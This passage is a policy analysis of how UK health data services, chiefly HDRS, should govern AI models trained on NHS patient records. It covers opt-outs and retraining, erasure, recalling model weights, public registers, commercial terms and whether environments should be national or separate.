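An updated model may need a fresh assessment. Regulators in the UK, the United States and Canada have published principles for agreeing expected changes in advance. For example, a plan might allow a company to adjust a stroke risk calculator to current stroke rates but require a new review before the company adds a variable.

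### If a patient opts out after training

A national data opt-out applies to later disclosures of a patient's data. It does not change completed analyses or models already trained on the data. Data protection law also gives patients the right to object to the use of their data, to have it corrected and sometimes to have it erased. But a controller can refuse some of these requests if granting them would prevent or seriously impair research.

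How a developer must respond to a patient's erasure request depends partly on whether the model contains personal data. If it doesn't, there is nothing about the patient to erase from it. If it does, the developer may have to retrain or delete the model to meet a valid request, according to the Information Commissioner's guidance on AI. This is another reason to avoid models that store patients' records.

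If a GP record wrongly says that a woman smokes, the calculator will overestimate her risk until the practice corrects the entry. The same mistake in one of 400,000 training records would barely change the model's weights. A mistake that affects thousands of records, such as HbA1c results in the wrong units, could change the weights substantially and would justify retraining.

Retraining Foresight after every opt-out would be impractical. Its training took four days, and Ivarsson puts the share of people who have opted out at 3–5%, which would be roughly 2 to 3 million people in England. Retraining it yearly, leaving out everyone who had opted out since the last version, would be much more realistic. Patients should know before training begins that an opt-out would not take effect until the next retraining.

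Developers can also reduce the work by dividing patients into groups and training a separate model on each. The system combines the models' predictions, and when someone opts out, the developers retrain only the model for that person's group. With 20 equal groups, retraining takes about a twentieth of the computing time. But each model is trained on fewer patients with any given rare disease, which would weaken one of the main arguments for training on the whole population.

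### Whether anyone can recall a model

If a model runs as a query service, its operator can switch it off. A company can usually disable its product or send hospitals a corrected version, and device rules may require it to act if the product is unsafe. These measures stop doctors from using the model, but they do not prove that every copy of the weights has been deleted, because one may survive in a backup or on a researcher's computer.

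A contract can require recipients to delete the file, but the controller then largely has to trust that they have done so, as UK Biobank found with its older downloads. If the stroke team publishes its weights openly, it can issue a warning and a better version, but it cannot recall the original weights.

Most UK data holders overwrite old versions of their data when they update it, according to a Nesta finding cited in *Pharmaceutical industry priorities for the Health Data Research Service* (2026), a report by the ABPI, the drug industry's trade body. A team investigating or replacing a faulty model might therefore be unable to recreate the extract used to build it. The ABPI wants data holders to archive dated versions.

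Archiving the old extract would help auditors but would also preserve the records of people who later opted out. The controller could allow access to the archive only to investigate a fault, and exclude those people's records from any new training. It should also set a date for deleting the archive, perhaps linked to how long hospitals will use the model, so that these records are not kept indefinitely.

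### What patients can find out

Each environment may keep its own register of data uses, as South West SDE does, so a patient in Bristol might have to check regional and national registers and the websites of individual research programmes. medConfidential wants one register that covers all uses of health data, including those through HDRS. A single register would also make it harder to overlook a project like Foresight.

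When patients are told about a project matters more for AI than for most research, because opting out after a model has been trained may have no effect on it. Environments should publish a register entry before training starts, giving the model's purpose, the datasets and the controller. After release, they should add who holds the model and whether it is still in use. A register limited to data projects could miss this information, because a hospital can use a trained model without receiving any research data.

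The ABPI argues that competitors could learn a company's plans from an early study, such as a count of patients with a particular disease, and suggests delaying disclosure. A delay may be reasonable for a simple count, which leaves no trained model behind. It is much harder to justify when a company is training a model, because patients could lose their only effective chance to object.

### What the public accepts from companies

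Ivarsson told the Lords committee that patients and the public were largely comfortable with commercial use if it served the public good and returned value to the health system. HDRS depends on future income from companies, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The conditions are as important as the support, and they suggest that telling people only that their data is secure will not be enough.

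Low opt-out rates are weaker evidence, because many people may not know about the choice. Ivarsson wants people to make an "informed opt-out", and said HDRS was not sure the current system achieved this. Blackwood pointed to consent rates above 90% among patients with cancer or rare diseases at Genomics England, which she also chaired. Many of those patients had spent years looking for an answer. She said rates were similarly high in a study of newborn babies, but both groups had been asked for consent. None of these figures shows whether people would accept a company selling the NHS a model trained on NHS records without individual consent.

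HDRS has promised to involve patients through advisory committees. This would mean more if the committees saw proposals before training and published their advice, including any that HDRS rejected. One committee member, Robert Winston, thought the service might be "a little bit too sanguine" about public trust.

HDRS has not settled its financial terms. As a government company, it must follow public rules on spending, subsidies and contracts, and Ivarsson said its charges would cover the full cost of the service. HDRS was also considering whether to seek intellectual property rights. Its board will decide, with the agreement of the Department of Health and Social Care and the Treasury. Committee members asked whether small British companies or NHS researchers would pay less, but HDRS had made no commitment.

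A fee that covers only costs would leave most of the profit from a successful model with the company. The NHS could instead ask for a share of sales, a lower price or free use in the hospitals that supplied the data. A high fee or demanding terms might drive away small companies, which Ivarsson said already buy data abroad because access in the UK takes so long.

The ABPI wants companies to have the same access as academics. It says some data holders exclude companies or require an academic to lead the study. This complaint is fair if the company's project meets the same test of public benefit as an academic one, though data holders could still charge companies and academics different prices.

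The industry's request to export data is more difficult, as the ABPI wants HDRS to send patient records to accredited environments elsewhere, including abroad. Regulators may ask to see the data behind a medicine's approval, and researchers may need patients from several countries to study a rare disease. Ivarsson's starting position is closer to "a reading library than a lending library". Our Future Health's *How we make data available for research* describes a compromise in which its own TRE is the default, but it can accredit another that meets the same standards. The controller still has another operator to supervise for each additional environment.

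### One national service or separate environments

Researchers have good reasons to want a single national service. Ivarsson described people who took maternity leave and still had no data when they returned. The ABPI says that for more than three years NHS England and its predecessor lacked the capacity to link GP and hospital records for the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, even though the permissions and a contract were in place. A national service could also give all researchers the same rules on AI and give patients one place to complain.

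The records could stay in separate databases. The ABPI supports leaving data with its current holders because earlier attempts to centralise it failed, partly due to public opposition. Blackwood told peers that the public was uncomfortable with one organisation controlling a single store of data.

Supporters of separate environments can point to practical advantages too. Local staff know how their hospitals record data, and patients may trust an organisation they know. Each environment can try its own methods, as OpenSAFELY did by keeping researchers away from individual records. A fault or a loss of trust in one need not stop research in the others. When UK Biobank closed its platform, for example, researchers could still work in SAIL or the Scottish safe havens.

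But independence has also allowed weak controls to persist. Wellcome's *Health Data Research Service (HDRS) Digital Ecosystem Analysis*, the report by Nesta and its partners, found that no organisation had a mandate to set standards across the whole system. The PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean* argues that HDRS could help create consistent rules. It compares the UK with the European Union, whose new health data law requires secure environments across the system.

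The best arrangement is probably for environments to remain separately run but follow common rules. HDRS could handle applications, publish the register and pay for shared tools, while each environment continued to manage its own data. Every operator would have to check outputs, test models before release and name someone responsible for each released model.

HDRS should not accredit the environments. It funds many of them and needs income from researchers by about 2030, so it would have a financial reason to keep a weak environment open. An independent accreditor could inspect HDRS's own service on the same terms. If an operator repeatedly released models without testing them, the accreditor could suspend it, and data controllers could stop supplying records until the operator had fixed the problem.
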